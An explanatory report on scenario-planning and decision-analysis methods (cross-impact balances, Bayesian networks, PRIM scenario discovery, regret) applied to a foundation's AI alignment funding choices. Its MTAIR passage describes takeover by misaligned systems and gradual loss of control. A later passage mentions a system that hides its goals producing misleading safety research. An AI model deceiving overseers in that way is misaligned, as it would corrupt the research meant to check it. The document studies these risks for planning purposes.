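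If the foundation changes only regulation to strong, the configuration fails. Strong regulation still has a total of −1 and weak regulation +1, so the pressure on the government is to relax the rules. The full results are as follows:

| Progress | Rivalry | Regulation | Total for chosen progress | Total for chosen rivalry | Total for chosen regulation | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | High | Strong | 0 | +1 | −1 | No |
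| Fast | High | Weak | +3 | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Fast | Low | Strong | −3 | −1 | +2 | No |
| Fast | Low | Weak | 0 | −2 | −2 | No |
| Slow | High | Strong | 0 | −2 | −2 | No |
| Slow | High | Weak | −3 | −1 | +2 | No |
| Slow | Low | Strong | +3 | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Slow | Low | Weak | 0 | +1 | −1 | No |

Only two of the eight configurations hold, a race without rules and a slower world with them, although no pair of values is impossible.

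The totals can also link drivers that have no direct influence on each other. Weimer-Jehle gives the example of five acquaintances who each agree with a statement, disagree with it or are indifferent. Of the 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations of opinions, two are consistent with how the five influence each other. Tom and Ray share an opinion in both, though neither directly influences the other.

Summing scores also helps with conflicts among three values, which pair judgements can miss. Weimer-Jehle proves that a table of pair scores can represent any system with a finite number of states, although the user may have to add drivers. A planner could add total spending as a driver to handle the earlier conflict among the number of developers, what each spends and what investors provide.

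### What happens when a score changes

The foundation's scores are guesses. Nobody has measured how strongly fast progress pushes governments to regulate, and another group of experts might score it +2 instead of +1. Strong and weak regulation would then tie at zero whenever progress is fast and rivalry is high, and a third configuration would hold, a race under strong rules. At +3, the race without rules would no longer hold, leaving only the race under strong rules and the slower regulated world. A small disagreement about voters would therefore change whether the foundation should expect regulation to survive a race.

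Some other changes make no difference. If high rivalry's influence on fast progress were scored +3 instead of +2, the same two configurations would hold. Weimer-Jehle also shows that doubling every score leaves the results unchanged, so experts need to agree only on how strong the influences are relative to one another.

The foundation can therefore vary each doubtful score and see which ones affect the results. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) does this on a larger scale for Germany's energy transition. The study has 15 drivers with three values each, which gives 14,348,907 configurations and 1,890 scores. Each score has a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The study runs the analysis 10,000 times, changing the scores slightly each time and varying those with low confidence the most.

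This deals with random errors but not mistakes that all the experts share. In this study, one language model played all five experts on the panel and generated both their debate and their agreed scores. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so a critic can at least check the reason for any score. But five characters played by one model probably share its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people from different fields.

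Ross and Ross also include an outcome, Germany's success in cutting emissions, among their 15 drivers. This makes sense for describing a system, since poor results can lead a government to tighten its policies, but it makes the scenarios unsuitable for testing a plan to cut emissions. A second simulated panel then chose its preferred future, and in the last stage a third panel turned only that future into numbers for energy models. To test a policy, a planner would have to go back to the wider range of futures.

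Invented scores are a weakness, but the foundation can't fix this by leaving them out. If it campaigns for regulation, it already assumes something about how governments behave during a race. Writing that assumption down as −2 lets an expert on regulation argue that it should be −1.

### Unstable configurations and how to change course

A more serious objection is that a planner may stop considering configurations that don't last. If the foundation's campaign succeeds during a race, the immediate result will be fast progress, high rivalry and strong regulation, a configuration missing from its two-scenario set. Such a period can matter a great deal in alignment strategy even if it lasts only a few months, since a developer can release a dangerous model in a day.

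To study these periods, Weimer-Jehle describes starting from any configuration, moving each driver to the value with the highest total, and repeating until nothing changes. Suppose the campaign wins a strong law in the middle of a race. Fast and slow progress now tie at zero, high rivalry has a total of +1, and strong regulation has −1. Progress and rivalry stay as they are, but the government drops the strong regulation, and the race without rules returns.

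Suppose instead that the developers agree to a truce, which lowers rivalry while progress is fast and regulation is weak. Strong regulation receives +1 from low rivalry and +1 from fast progress, so the government acts. Fast progress then has a total of −1 − 2 = −3, so progress slows. With slow progress and strong regulation, high rivalry has a total of −2, so rivalry stays low even if the truce expires. On these scores, the foundation should spend its money on a truce.

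That advice depends on a score that doesn't affect the list of stable scenarios. If the effect of strong regulation on fast progress were scored −3 instead of −2, the same two scenarios would be stable. But a law passed during a race would slow progress, slower progress would ease rivalry, and the government would no longer be under pressure to repeal the law. The campaign would work, provided the law survived until rivalry fell. A planner who looked only at the two stable scenarios would not notice that the best choice had changed.

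The order in which drivers change can also affect which scenario results. Suppose progress is slow, rivalry is high and regulation is strong, and the scores favour lower rivalry and weaker regulation. If rivalry eases first, the world settles into the slower regulated scenario. If the government weakens the rules first, the strongest remaining push is towards fast progress, and a race begins. Weimer-Jehle gives four rules for choosing which drivers move first. The same configurations hold under all four, but different rules can lead from the same starting point to different configurations. Some sets of scores also produce an endless cycle, such as one where accidents lead to regulation, governments relax it after quiet years, and accidents return.

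These steps have no dates. The foundation learns that a truce must last until regulation is in place and progress has slowed, but not whether that takes six months or six years. Ross and Ross add time by dividing 2025 to 2050 into five-year periods and randomly disturbing the totals in each, so that a driver sometimes changes value. They acknowledge that their method still looks for states in which a system settles and does not model a break in how the system works. They also warn that a configuration can be arithmetically consistent and still make a poor story.

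The foundation could keep the two stable scenarios and add any unstable configuration that its plan would pass through. For a campaign, it would add a scenario in which the law has just passed and the race continues.

### How climate researchers separated causes, results and policies

The best-known test of cross-impact balances on a published scenario set comes from climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a report on future emissions built around four storylines. Its writers relied mainly on judgement to make each storyline coherent, much as groups using intuitive logics do. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied cross-impact balances to the drivers behind those storylines. They found that some of the published scenarios were much more self-consistent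 than others, and that the report had under-represented highly self-consistent futures in which coal powered economic growth.

This omission matters more than the uneven consistency. A government that tested its climate policy against the published set would have seen too few scenarios in which cutting emissions was especially hard. The finding depends on the experts' scores, but it gave the writers of later scenarios a specific gap to look for.

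Climate researchers then restructured their scenarios. In the older set, each storyline led to its own emissions, and none included new climate policy. The newer framework separates social and economic change, the level of warming, and policy. Its five "shared socioeconomic pathways" describe factors such as population, education, technology and international cooperation, and include no new climate policies. A researcher can combine a pathway with a level of warming and ask which policies would limit warming to that level under that pathway.

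| Part of the framework | Climate research | Possible equivalent for AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Population, economic growth, technology, cooperation | Speed of progress, rivalry, number of developers |
| Outcome | Level of warming | Level of risk of losing control of AI |
| Levers | Carbon prices, rules on energy use | Testing rules, limits on computing power |

The researchers chose the pathways by asking how hard it would be for each society to cut emissions and how hard to adapt to a warmer climate. They then looked for the drivers behind these difficulties. In one study, 25 experts helped identify 13 drivers, and researchers used cross-impact balances to rank about 1.5 million combinations of them by self-consistency. An alignment planner could similarly ask how hard it would be to prevent a loss of control and how hard to recover from one. A society in which prevention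 is hard can still succeed, so the scenario leaves open whether a plan works.

The comparison has limits. Physicists can estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but nobody can calculate the risk of losing control from the number of developers and the speed of progress. The separation also removes feedback, because the pathways leave out the economic damage from warming. Omitting feedback may be tolerable when the damage builds up over decades, but an AI accident could change regulation within weeks.

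### Influence matrices

A planner who has too many possible drivers can use a related table to decide which ones to study. Michel Godet, of the French *La Prospective* school, popularised a method that scores how strongly each driver influences every other, without recording whether the influence is positive or negative. If the foundation takes the larger score for each pair of drivers and ignores the signs, rivalry influences progress by 2 and regulation by 2, a total of 4. Progress and regulation each total 3, so rivalry is the most influential driver, which fits its role in the truce. Progress receives the most influence, also 4, so it is the driver most likely to change because another driver has changed.

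Multiplying the scores along a chain gives indirect influence. Rivalry affects regulation by 2, and regulation affects progress by 2, so that chain adds 2 × 2 = 4 to rivalry's influence on progress. *EXIT*, a more recent method, also calculates indirect effects from experts' scores for direct ones. The ranking of drivers can change considerably as the planner includes longer chains, and sometimes it never settles. An influence matrix is a reasonable way to shorten a list of forty candidate drivers, but it can't show which scenarios are internally consistent, because it doesn't record whether regulation speeds up or slows progress.

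### Causal graphs and probabilities

Cross-impact balances also don't estimate how likely each future is. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) objects to this in risk assessment, because a risk analyst would usually rather overestimate risk than underestimate it. The six configurations that failed in the foundation's example might together have a 30% chance of occurring at some point, and one of them might be the most dangerous. Roponen and Salo, in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, propose a version that uses probabilities.

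Another option is a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. A Bayesian network adds probabilities to the graph. For each variable, the planner estimates the probability of each value given the values of the variables that point to it.

Suppose the foundation draws an arrow from regulation to rivalry. It puts the chance of strong regulation at 40%, and the chance of high rivalry at 30% if regulation is strong and 80% if it is weak. The overall chance of high rivalry is

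0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 60%

The foundation can also reason backwards from evidence. If it learns that rivalry is low, the chance that regulation is strong rises from 40% to 70% (0.28 ÷ 0.40), because low rivalry is evidence of strong regulation. But if it brokers a truce that lowers rivalry, the chance of strong regulation stays at 40%, because this graph has no arrow from rivalry to regulation. A planner choosing between actions needs to know the effects of changing a driver, which can be quite different from what observing the driver would suggest.

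The graph has no arrow from rivalry to regulation, although in the earlier table of scores low rivalry promotes regulation. The foundation can't just add the arrow, because that would create a loop. Bayesian networks don't allow loops, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts. The usual solution is to give each driver a separate box for each year, so that rivalry in 2027 affects regulation in 2028, which affects rivalry in 2029. This handles feedback and adds the dates that cross-impact balances lack. It also makes the graph much larger, since three drivers over five years need 15 boxes.

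The number of estimates grows even faster. A two-valued box needs 2ⁿ probabilities if n two-valued boxes point to it, so two causes require 4 and ten require 1,024. To save effort, planners often treat a model's inputs as unrelated, but Jackson and colleagues say this is seldom justified. Five inputs have 10 pairs that could be related, and ten inputs have 45.

The arrows can be wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls the structure of the graph a strong assumption that is difficult to validate fully. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, and readers are less likely to notice it. The method is also fairly new in this field. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which proposes using Bayesian networks to define unacceptable levels of risk, describes their use in AI risk management as underexplored.

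### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disagreements about AI safety and how they were connected. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project expanded it into a causal map of AI risk, using published work and conversations with researchers. The project presented the results in a 2021 series of eight posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, and a 2022 summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*.

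The map starts with the inputs to AI progress, such as better hardware and findings from neuroscience. These lead to possible routes to high-level machine intelligence and to the question of whether progress would then be sudden or gradual. Another part is about whether a trained system might develop its own goals. The map then covers which kinds of safety research could help, either by aligning a system before it becomes powerful or by letting people correct it afterwards. It ends with two kinds of failure, one in which a misaligned system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over everyone else and one in which people gradually lose control.

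The map therefore separates causes, safety measures and catastrophes more clearly than most lists of AI risks do. It also shows how one disagreement depends on another. For example, people disagree about whether advanced systems will pursue goals. The answer affects whether such a system would try to improve itself, which affects how sudden progress might be. Two people who disagree about sudden progress can trace their dispute back to the question about goals and argue about that instead.

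The team explained that an arrow on the map means only that information about one box should change the estimate for another, not necessarily that the first causes the second. This significantly limits the map as a planning tool. In the foundation's network, for example, news of low rivalry raised the chance of strong regulation, but a truce did not. A planner has to check which arrows in a part of the map represent causes before using that part to choose an action. The planner would also have to pick a few boxes as drivers, because the full map has far too many combinations for a scenario set.

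The project made more progress on mapping the drivers than on estimating probabilities. In 2021 the team planned to ask experts for probabilities and use them to calculate the chance of each catastrophe. It first had to find out whether experts meant the same things by terms such as "high-level machine intelligence". The team designed an exercise in which people sorted cards with AI terms into groups and explained their choices, but at that stage it had tried this only internally. The summary report describes an initial version of the software that could accept probability estimates, but this was not yet a model filled with tested estimates.

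The time required was probably part of the reason. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on automating this work, estimates that turning one argument into a formal model took 200 to 400 hours of expert time, and that updating a model meant rebuilding most of it. The thesis uses language models to extract the structure and the probabilities from written arguments. This reduces the time needed to make the maps, though someone still has to check the arrows.

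### How precise the numbers need to be

Numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. The same thesis chapter gives six probabilities for Joseph Carlsmith's argument that AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. They cover steps such as whether developers build advanced AI this century and whether it is misaligned despite their efforts. Multiplying them gives

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.65 = 6.4%

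The chapter reports a risk of 5%, but its six estimates multiply to 6.4%. If each estimate were a tenth too high, the true result would be 3.4%, so even small errors can nearly halve the answer. However, because the estimates are numbers, anyone with a calculator can find the chapter's mistake, which would not be possible if the argument had only called the risk "significant".

*Discussion*, a later chapter of the thesis, defends using numbers on similar grounds. It recommends giving ranges, stating the assumptions behind each estimate, and testing which estimates affect the conclusion. Often it is enough to know whether a probability is closer to 0.1 or to 0.9. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) goes further and recommends ways to express uncertainty that don't require experts to give probabilities.

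The precision the foundation needs depends on its decision. Suppose it would pay for a truce if the chance of high rivalry were above 50%, and for alignment research otherwise. If its experts' estimates run from 60% to 90%, it can pay for the truce without settling their disagreement. If they run from 35% to 75%, adding a decimal place to each estimate won't help, and the foundation should find out which arrow or score the experts disagree about.

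## Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

The foundation could ignore its experts' disagreement about rivalry as long as every estimate led to the same choice. Researchers at RAND built a method called robust decision making around this idea. The planner fixes a plan, uses a computer model to try it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and only then asks which uncertainties matter. The planner describes the failures in a step called scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines the scenarios from this step as sets of futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals.

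### Models that nobody trusts to predict

In the early 1980s RAND worked extensively on computer models of combat. When a British task force sailed for the Falklands in April 1982, sceptical colleagues challenged the models' supporters to predict the war. The supporters declined because they thought the models gave insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful that insight could be if nobody could trust the models' predictions.

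Steven Bankes, who worked at RAND, later answered by separating two uses of a model. Engineers can test a model of a bridge until it is a fair substitute for the bridge. Nobody can test a model of a war that way, but it can still show what follows from each of many assumptions. A company can work out how small a lead would ruin its plan without knowing how far ahead of its rivals it will be in 2030.

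In a review of RAND's defence work, Davis (2012) calls uncertainty "deep" when people don't know which model describes the situation, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the results. AI alignment has all three problems. Researchers disagree about how training gives a system its goals and about the chance of disaster, and they would disagree about how many years of better medicine to give up to reduce that chance.

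The planner begins by listing the uncertain drivers, the levers, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. These relationships usually become the computer model. After the runs, the planner looks for what the failures have in common, changes the plan and tests it again. The aim is a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures even if it isn't the best in any of them. Like assumption-based planning, this method tests a plan's assumptions, but a computer can try far more combinations of failed assumptions than a group of people can.

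### A six-month testing plan in 1,000 futures

The company that wanted to test every new model for six months knew its plan would fail if competition was strong and there was no testing rule, but it had to decide in advance what counted as "strong". With scenario discovery, it can instead set that threshold based on the cases in which the plan fails.

Suppose its model has three drivers. The company's lead is the time before a rival can finish a comparable model, anywhere from 0 to 15 months. The law requires rivals to test for between 0 and 6 months. The third driver is the price of chips. The plan fails if a rival releases first, which happens when

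lead + legally required testing time < 6 months

The company draws 1,000 random combinations of the three drivers, and the plan fails in 200 of them.

Those 200 futures then need a short description. Most analysts use the patient rule induction method (PRIM) for this. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) explains how it works. The program starts with a region that includes every run. For each driver, it tests cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of the range. It then makes the best cut and repeats the process on what is left.

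With slices of 5%, each first cut would remove 50 runs:

| Slice to remove | Failures lost | Share of the remaining 950 runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Longest leads | 0 | 21.1% |
| Shortest leads | 47 | 16.1% |
| Longest required tests | 1 | 20.9% |
| Shortest required tests | 20 | 18.9% |
| Highest chip prices | 10 | 20.0% |
| Lowest chip prices | 10 | 20.0% |

The program first removes the runs with the longest leads. After about 18 cuts, roughly 400 runs remain, all with leads below six months, and they include nearly all the failures. Every further cut loses some failures, so the program now alternates between removing runs with long leads and runs with long required tests. Cutting by chip price would not help, because chip price doesn't affect who releases first.

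Suppose that after another 15 or so cuts the region contains the runs with a lead under four months and required tests under four months. There are 180 of them, and 150 fail. Two measures describe how good this region is:

coverage = failures inside the region ÷ all failures = 150 ÷ 200 = 75%

density = failures inside the region ÷ all runs inside the region = 150 ÷ 180 = 83%

The 50 failures outside the region include futures with a five-month lead and no rule. The 30 successes inside it are mostly near the corner. For example, with a lead of three and a half months and three months of required tests, the rival releases two weeks too late. The company can remove the 180 runs inside the region and search the other 820 for a second region, which would become a second scenario.

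The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one bad cut does little harm. Some versions also try adding slices back at the end. By default, EMA Workbench, a free software package for this kind of analysis, cuts and adds back 5% at a time and keeps at least 5% of the runs in the region.

PRIM's regions fit poorly here because their sides run parallel to the axes. The real boundary is diagonal, since a month of lead and a month of required testing have the same effect. If the company used their sum as a single driver, "under six months" would contain every failure and nothing else. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen note that analysts can look for such combinations before running PRIM by using a statistical technique called principal components analysis. Here the sum is easy to interpret as the rival's earliest release date. In many other cases, the combination would be something like 0.6 times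 one driver minus 0.3 times another, and few managers could picture the future it describes.

### Choosing a region

The program gives the planner a series of regions, from the one that holds everything to the last small one. As the program cuts, coverage falls and density usually rises. The planner also wants a region that uses few drivers, since people have to understand and remember it.

Choosing the region with the highest density can be a mistake. In an example from TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for transport planners, the last region has a density of 99.6%, but it is defined by limits on six drivers and covers only 21% of the runs of interest. Someone who prepared only for that region would be unprepared for the other 79%.

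The testing company should choose a region based on how it would use the result. If it would only check on its rivals more often, it should use the 400-run region, which covers nearly every failure. Half the warnings would be false, but a false warning would do little harm. If it would cut its tests short, it needs the denser region, because every false warning could lead it to release a less safe model unnecessarily.

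Drivers that have categories instead of a range need more care, and AI scenario sets have many of them. Suppose the company adds a driver for which country leads in AI, with three values. Cutting one value might remove 330 runs at once, including 26 failures, and raise the density from 20% to 26%. Cutting the longest leads raises it only to 21.1%, so a program that maximised density would cut the country instead. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compare this rule with one that divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed. Under the second rule, the program would cut the longest leads, which gain 0.021 percentage points per run against 0.018 for the country. They found that the second rule gave better descriptions of the failures, and EMA Workbench uses it by default.

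Some analysts instead use a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the runs by yes-or-no questions about the drivers. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), trees often do better than PRIM on coverage and density, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy because a tree may need too many regions to cover the failures. A board of directors might not be able to use a set of eleven small regions, even if they fit the failures perfectly.

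Arzamasov and Böhm (2019) warn in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* that PRIM can also do badly when a model has many drivers and each run is slow. If a run takes an hour, 1,000 runs on one machine take about six weeks, and with 20 drivers they would still cover the possible combinations sparsely. One remedy is to let the program choose each new run where it would be most informative, such as near the edge of the region where the plan fails.

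### Energy, water and scenarios in bulk

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert demonstrated scenario discovery in 2010 on a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know which conditions would make this unacceptably expensive. According to Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, Bryant and Lempert varied nine drivers in an existing model of costs and emissions. The cost of producing biofuel ranged from $67 to $134 per unit, the supply of cheap plant material from 450 to 1,000 million tons, and the yield from 80 to 100 gallons per ton. Other drivers included how strongly motorists and oil producers respond to prices.

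A workshop would probably have picked two of the nine drivers and built a grid. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen object that planners who shorten a long list of drivers before examining the consequences can miss surprising combinations. Scenario discovery shortens the list last, so the laboratory would not have had to drop security at the start. But the search covers only the drivers that someone put into the model.

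The late reduction also helps when people disagree. An optimist and a pessimist may never agree on how fast AI will progress, but they can both accept a range that includes both their views and then find out whether the speed affects the plan.

Groves and Lempert had already applied the same approach to California's water supply in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (2007). They argue that a planner can write a story around a region found by statistical analysis, so that it describes a future that matters to the decision.

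RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* (2007) reports two experiments, done for the American defence department, in generating scenarios in bulk without first fixing a plan. One began with a reasonable but untested model. The other had no model and began with a list of conditions that might distinguish one situation from another, drawn from one analyst's thinking and a group's brainstorming. The researchers then tried several ways of making sense of the output, from ordinary sensitivity analysis to data mining. They judged each approach by whether it could work without a good starting model, how many dimensions it included, how thoroughly it explored them, and how good the resulting knowledge was.

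They concluded that generating scenarios in bulk could widen planners' sense of what is possible and show which parts of the world to monitor. They also called the work preliminary and said it needed much development. The aim was to prepare officials mentally for a crisis, which is a sensible use of scenarios. But an official who has a thousand futures and no plan to test against them has no reason to look at one before another.

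### How the plan, the threshold and the model shape the result

Scenario discovery produces scenarios that are relevant to the decision because the program restricts a driver's range only if doing so helps separate the futures where the plan fails from those where it works. Chip prices don't help separate them, so they are left out without anyone having to argue about them.

This search follows the rule that a scenario must not include the plan's success or failure, as long as the planner writes down the region and not the result. "A lead under four months and required tests under four months" describes only drivers, and the plan still works in 17% of those futures. But the region shouldn't be used to compare that plan with another, because the company chose it for the first plan's failures. A rival plan could look better there even if it is worse everywhere else. The company should search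 for the second plan's failures too, or label each run with whichever plan does best. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen modified PRIM to handle more than two labels, which lets a planner compare three or four plans in one search.

The region also depends on where the company sets the threshold for failure. If the company can tolerate a rival releasing up to two months earlier, and the assumptions about technology and rivals stay the same, only about 90 runs fail and the density of the same region drops from 83% to about 50%.

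The share of runs that fail isn't the plan's probability of failure either, because it depends on the ranges tested. If the company had let its lead vary from 0 to 30 months instead of 0 to 15, about 10% of the runs would have failed instead of 20%. Planners still need forecasters to estimate how likely the failing region is.

The results depend most on the model's assumptions. The company assumed that rivals start their required tests only after they finish training. If rivals can do half of the testing during training, each month of required tests delays them by only two weeks, and the plan fails in about 300 of the 1,000 runs. A wrong assumption affects every run, so increasing the number of runs to 100,000 would make the estimated failure rate more precise without correcting the error.

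Once the company trusts the region it has found, it can revise the plan. It might cut its tests to three months whenever its lead is under four months. Failures then fall from 200 to about 72, and the size of the lead becomes a signpost. But the model measures only who releases first. Shorter tests miss more faults, so the company needs a second measure of failure, or the search will keep leading to plans with less testing. Davis argues that analysts should routinely look for hedges like this revision. It is not enough for an official to accept a study's stated assumptions, because they may still be false.

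This method takes work. The National Research Council's *Sustainable Water and Environmental Management in the California Bay-Delta* (2012) points out that analysts have to learn unfamiliar statistics and rework existing models to run many more times than usual. Decision-makers also have to understand the results. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still defends the method because it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. That defence is fair when the model gets the main relationships roughly right.

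### Whether any AI model is good enough

The method seems to be rare in AI governance. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends using robust decision making and PRIM to test the plans of AI policy organisations. Its author knew of nobody doing this. That is weaker evidence than a survey, but the author follows the field closely enough to list several projects that model AI scenarios in other ways.

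RAND has explored AI crises mainly by having people play them out. Girven reports that a team there ran 52 two-hour exercises, drawn from nine scenarios about AGI, in which officials, researchers and business leaders decided how to respond. These took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. At that rate, 1,000 exercises would take about 27,000 hours. Games can show how officials hesitate or misunderstand each other, which a simple model would leave out, but they cannot cover enough combinations of conditions to find the boundary between those where a plan works and those where it fails.

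Planners can run models of AI progress enough times to search for conditions under which a plan fails. GATE, which the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, links investment in computing power to the automation of work and then to economic growth. The simulations published with *AI 2027* estimate when AI could automate AI research and how quickly more capable systems would follow. A labour ministry could use a model like GATE to look for the speeds of automation at which its retraining budget would run out. A foundation could use a model of AI research to see under which conditions its five-year programme would finish too late.

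Neither model calculates whether the resulting systems are aligned. A planner who wants to test an alignment plan has to add that part, and the answer then depends mostly on the addition. Suppose a model puts dangerous systems four years away, and the planner assumes that alignment needs eight years of research at today's pace. If AI speeds up that research by a factor of s during the last two years, researchers will complete

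2 + 2s years' worth of work

With s = 1, they complete four years' worth and the plan fails. They need s = 3 to finish in time. A takeoff model may estimate how much AI speeds up AI research in general, but whether alignment research would speed up as much is disputed. Optimists expect AI systems to do both kinds of work. Sceptics reply that researchers can easily measure whether a system has become more capable, while a system that hides its goals could produce misleading safety research. Scenario discovery would correctly show that the plan fails when s is below 3, but that result follows directly from the formula the planner wrote.

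The existing models are therefore good enough for some questions about timing, but not for judging whether an alignment technique will work. A planner can still learn something about whether a technique will work by making the choice of model a driver. One version might assume that alignment research speeds up with everything else, another that it doesn't speed up at all, and a third that early successes are misleading. If the programme fails in all three whenever dangerous systems arrive within three years, the foundation can act on that without settling which version is right. If it fails in only one, the foundation knows which disagreement to spend money on resolving.

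Another reason to keep several models in use is that organisations sharing one might fail together. The LessWrong proposal notes this risk, though it suggests that AI policy organisations could adapt one shared, open model, which would be cheaper than each building its own. At present their plans differ partly because their assumptions do, so a shock that ruins one organisation's plan may leave another's intact.

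## One alignment choice set out under each structure

A foundation without a trustworthy model of alignment can still write down its own guesses and see which affect its decision. The earlier example was a choice between spending $20 million on alignment research and spending it on a campaign for an enforced slowdown. This section adds a third option, an equal split. The case and its numbers are illustrative. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a 2025 forum post, describes a real dispute between people who want international coordination to stop the race to superintelligence and people who want to make the transition go well even during a race. According to the post, which side people take depends mainly on how badly they expect a race to end and how realistic they think a slowdown is.

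The campaign also has a real counterpart. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

The foundation's two drivers are alignment difficulty (easier or harder) and political will (low or high). It measures political will as it stands before the campaign begins. For each configuration, it estimates the percentage chance that the world avoids an AI catastrophe under each plan.

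| Alignment | Political will | Research | Campaign | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Low | 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Easier | High | 85 | 80 | 84 |
| Harder | Low | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Harder | High | 30 | 70 | 55 |
| Average | | 53.75 | 56.25 | 57.25 |

$20 million could do far less than these figures imply. Making the gaps between the plans a hundred times smaller would be more realistic and wouldn't change their ranking.

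The split scores 55 in the last configuration because either half of the money might be enough to prevent a catastrophe. If the research half has a 25% chance of doing so, the campaign half has a 40% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.75 × 0.60 = 55%. Many plans lack this advantage. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work.

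If the four configurations are equally likely, the average for research is (80 + 85 + 20 + 30) ÷ 4 = 53.75. The split has the highest average even though it isn't the best plan in any single configuration, so a planner who listed only the best plan for each scenario would leave it out.

### Regret

Regret is how much worse a plan does than the best available plan in the same configuration:

regret = best payoff in the configuration − payoff of the chosen plan

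| Alignment | Political will | Research | Campaign | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Low | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Easier | High | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Harder | Low | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Harder | High | 40 | 0 | 15 |
| Largest regret | | 40 | 20 | 15 |

If the foundation doesn't trust any probabilities, it can choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. This rule also favours the split.

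The regrets show which scenarios deserve the foundation's attention. Harder alignment with low political will is the most frightening of the four, but the plans differ there by only 5 points, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm. With harder alignment and high political will, the wrong plan could score 40 points lower than the right one.

An option's regret depends on which other options are being considered, a property that Halpern and Leung (2016) call menu dependence in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*. Suppose someone proposes a campaign for a permanent ban on advanced AI, with scores of 40, 50, 10 and 80 in the four configurations. Its largest regret is 40, so the foundation would reject it. But its score of 80 raises the split's regret in the last configuration from 15 to 25. The slowdown campaign's largest regret is still 20, so adding an option that the foundation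 would reject makes the slowdown campaign beat the split.

Joyce (2005), in *Decision Theory*, treats such reversals as irrational unless the new option provides information about the world. He cites a study in which doctors became less likely to prescribe ibuprofen when they could also prescribe an inferior drug. Averages don't have this problem, since the ban's average of 45 doesn't change the averages of the other three options. The foundation should therefore check a regret result by recalculating it without any option it isn't seriously considering.

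### The value of information

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the value of information as the benefit of learning how an uncertainty turns out before choosing. The paper notes that analysts measure it in different ways when the decision-maker is averse to risk. The foundation is simply trying to maximise the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so it can compare averages:

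value of information = average payoff when choosing with the information − average payoff when choosing without it

If the foundation knew both drivers, it would choose research in the first three configurations and the campaign in the last, for an average of (80 + 85 + 20 + 70) ÷ 4 = 63.75. Without that information, it would choose the split and average 57.25. Knowing both drivers is therefore worth 6.5 points.

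Now suppose it could learn only how hard alignment is:

| What the foundation learns | Research | Campaign | Split | Gain over the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easier | 82.5 | 70 | 78 | 4.5 |
| Alignment is harder | 25 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 6 |
| Political will is low | 50 | 37.5 | 45 | 5 |
| Political will is high | 57.5 | 75 | 69.5 | 5.5 |

It would choose research if alignment were easier and the campaign if alignment were harder, for an average gain of (4.5 + 6) ÷ 2 = 5.25 points. Learning only about political will would also give an average gain of (5 + 5.5) ÷ 2 = 5.25 points.

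The values of knowing each driver alone add up to 10.5 points, but knowing both is worth only 6.5. Once the foundation knows one driver, learning the other adds 1.25 points. Such a gap is normal. *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* shows that the separate values sum to the value of knowing everything only under certain conditions. A foundation that valued two studies separately could therefore pay far too much for the pair.

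Real studies are also imperfect. If a study of alignment difficulty gave the right answer 80% of the time, the foundation would still follow it, and would average 71 points after an "easier" result and 48 after a "harder" one, or 59.5 overall. The study would be worth 2.25 points, less than half the value of a study that was always right. If paying for it took 3 points from the remaining grants, the foundation should skip it.

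### Importance to outcomes and importance to choices

Suppose the foundation adds a third driver, whether terrorists can use AI to make a biological weapon. If they can, every entry in the payoff table falls by 15 points, because neither research nor the campaign would affect this danger. The averages become 38.75 for research, 41.25 for the campaign and 42.25 for the split. The world is much more dangerous, but every gap between the plans is the same, so knowing whether terrorists can make the weapon would not help the foundation choose a plan.

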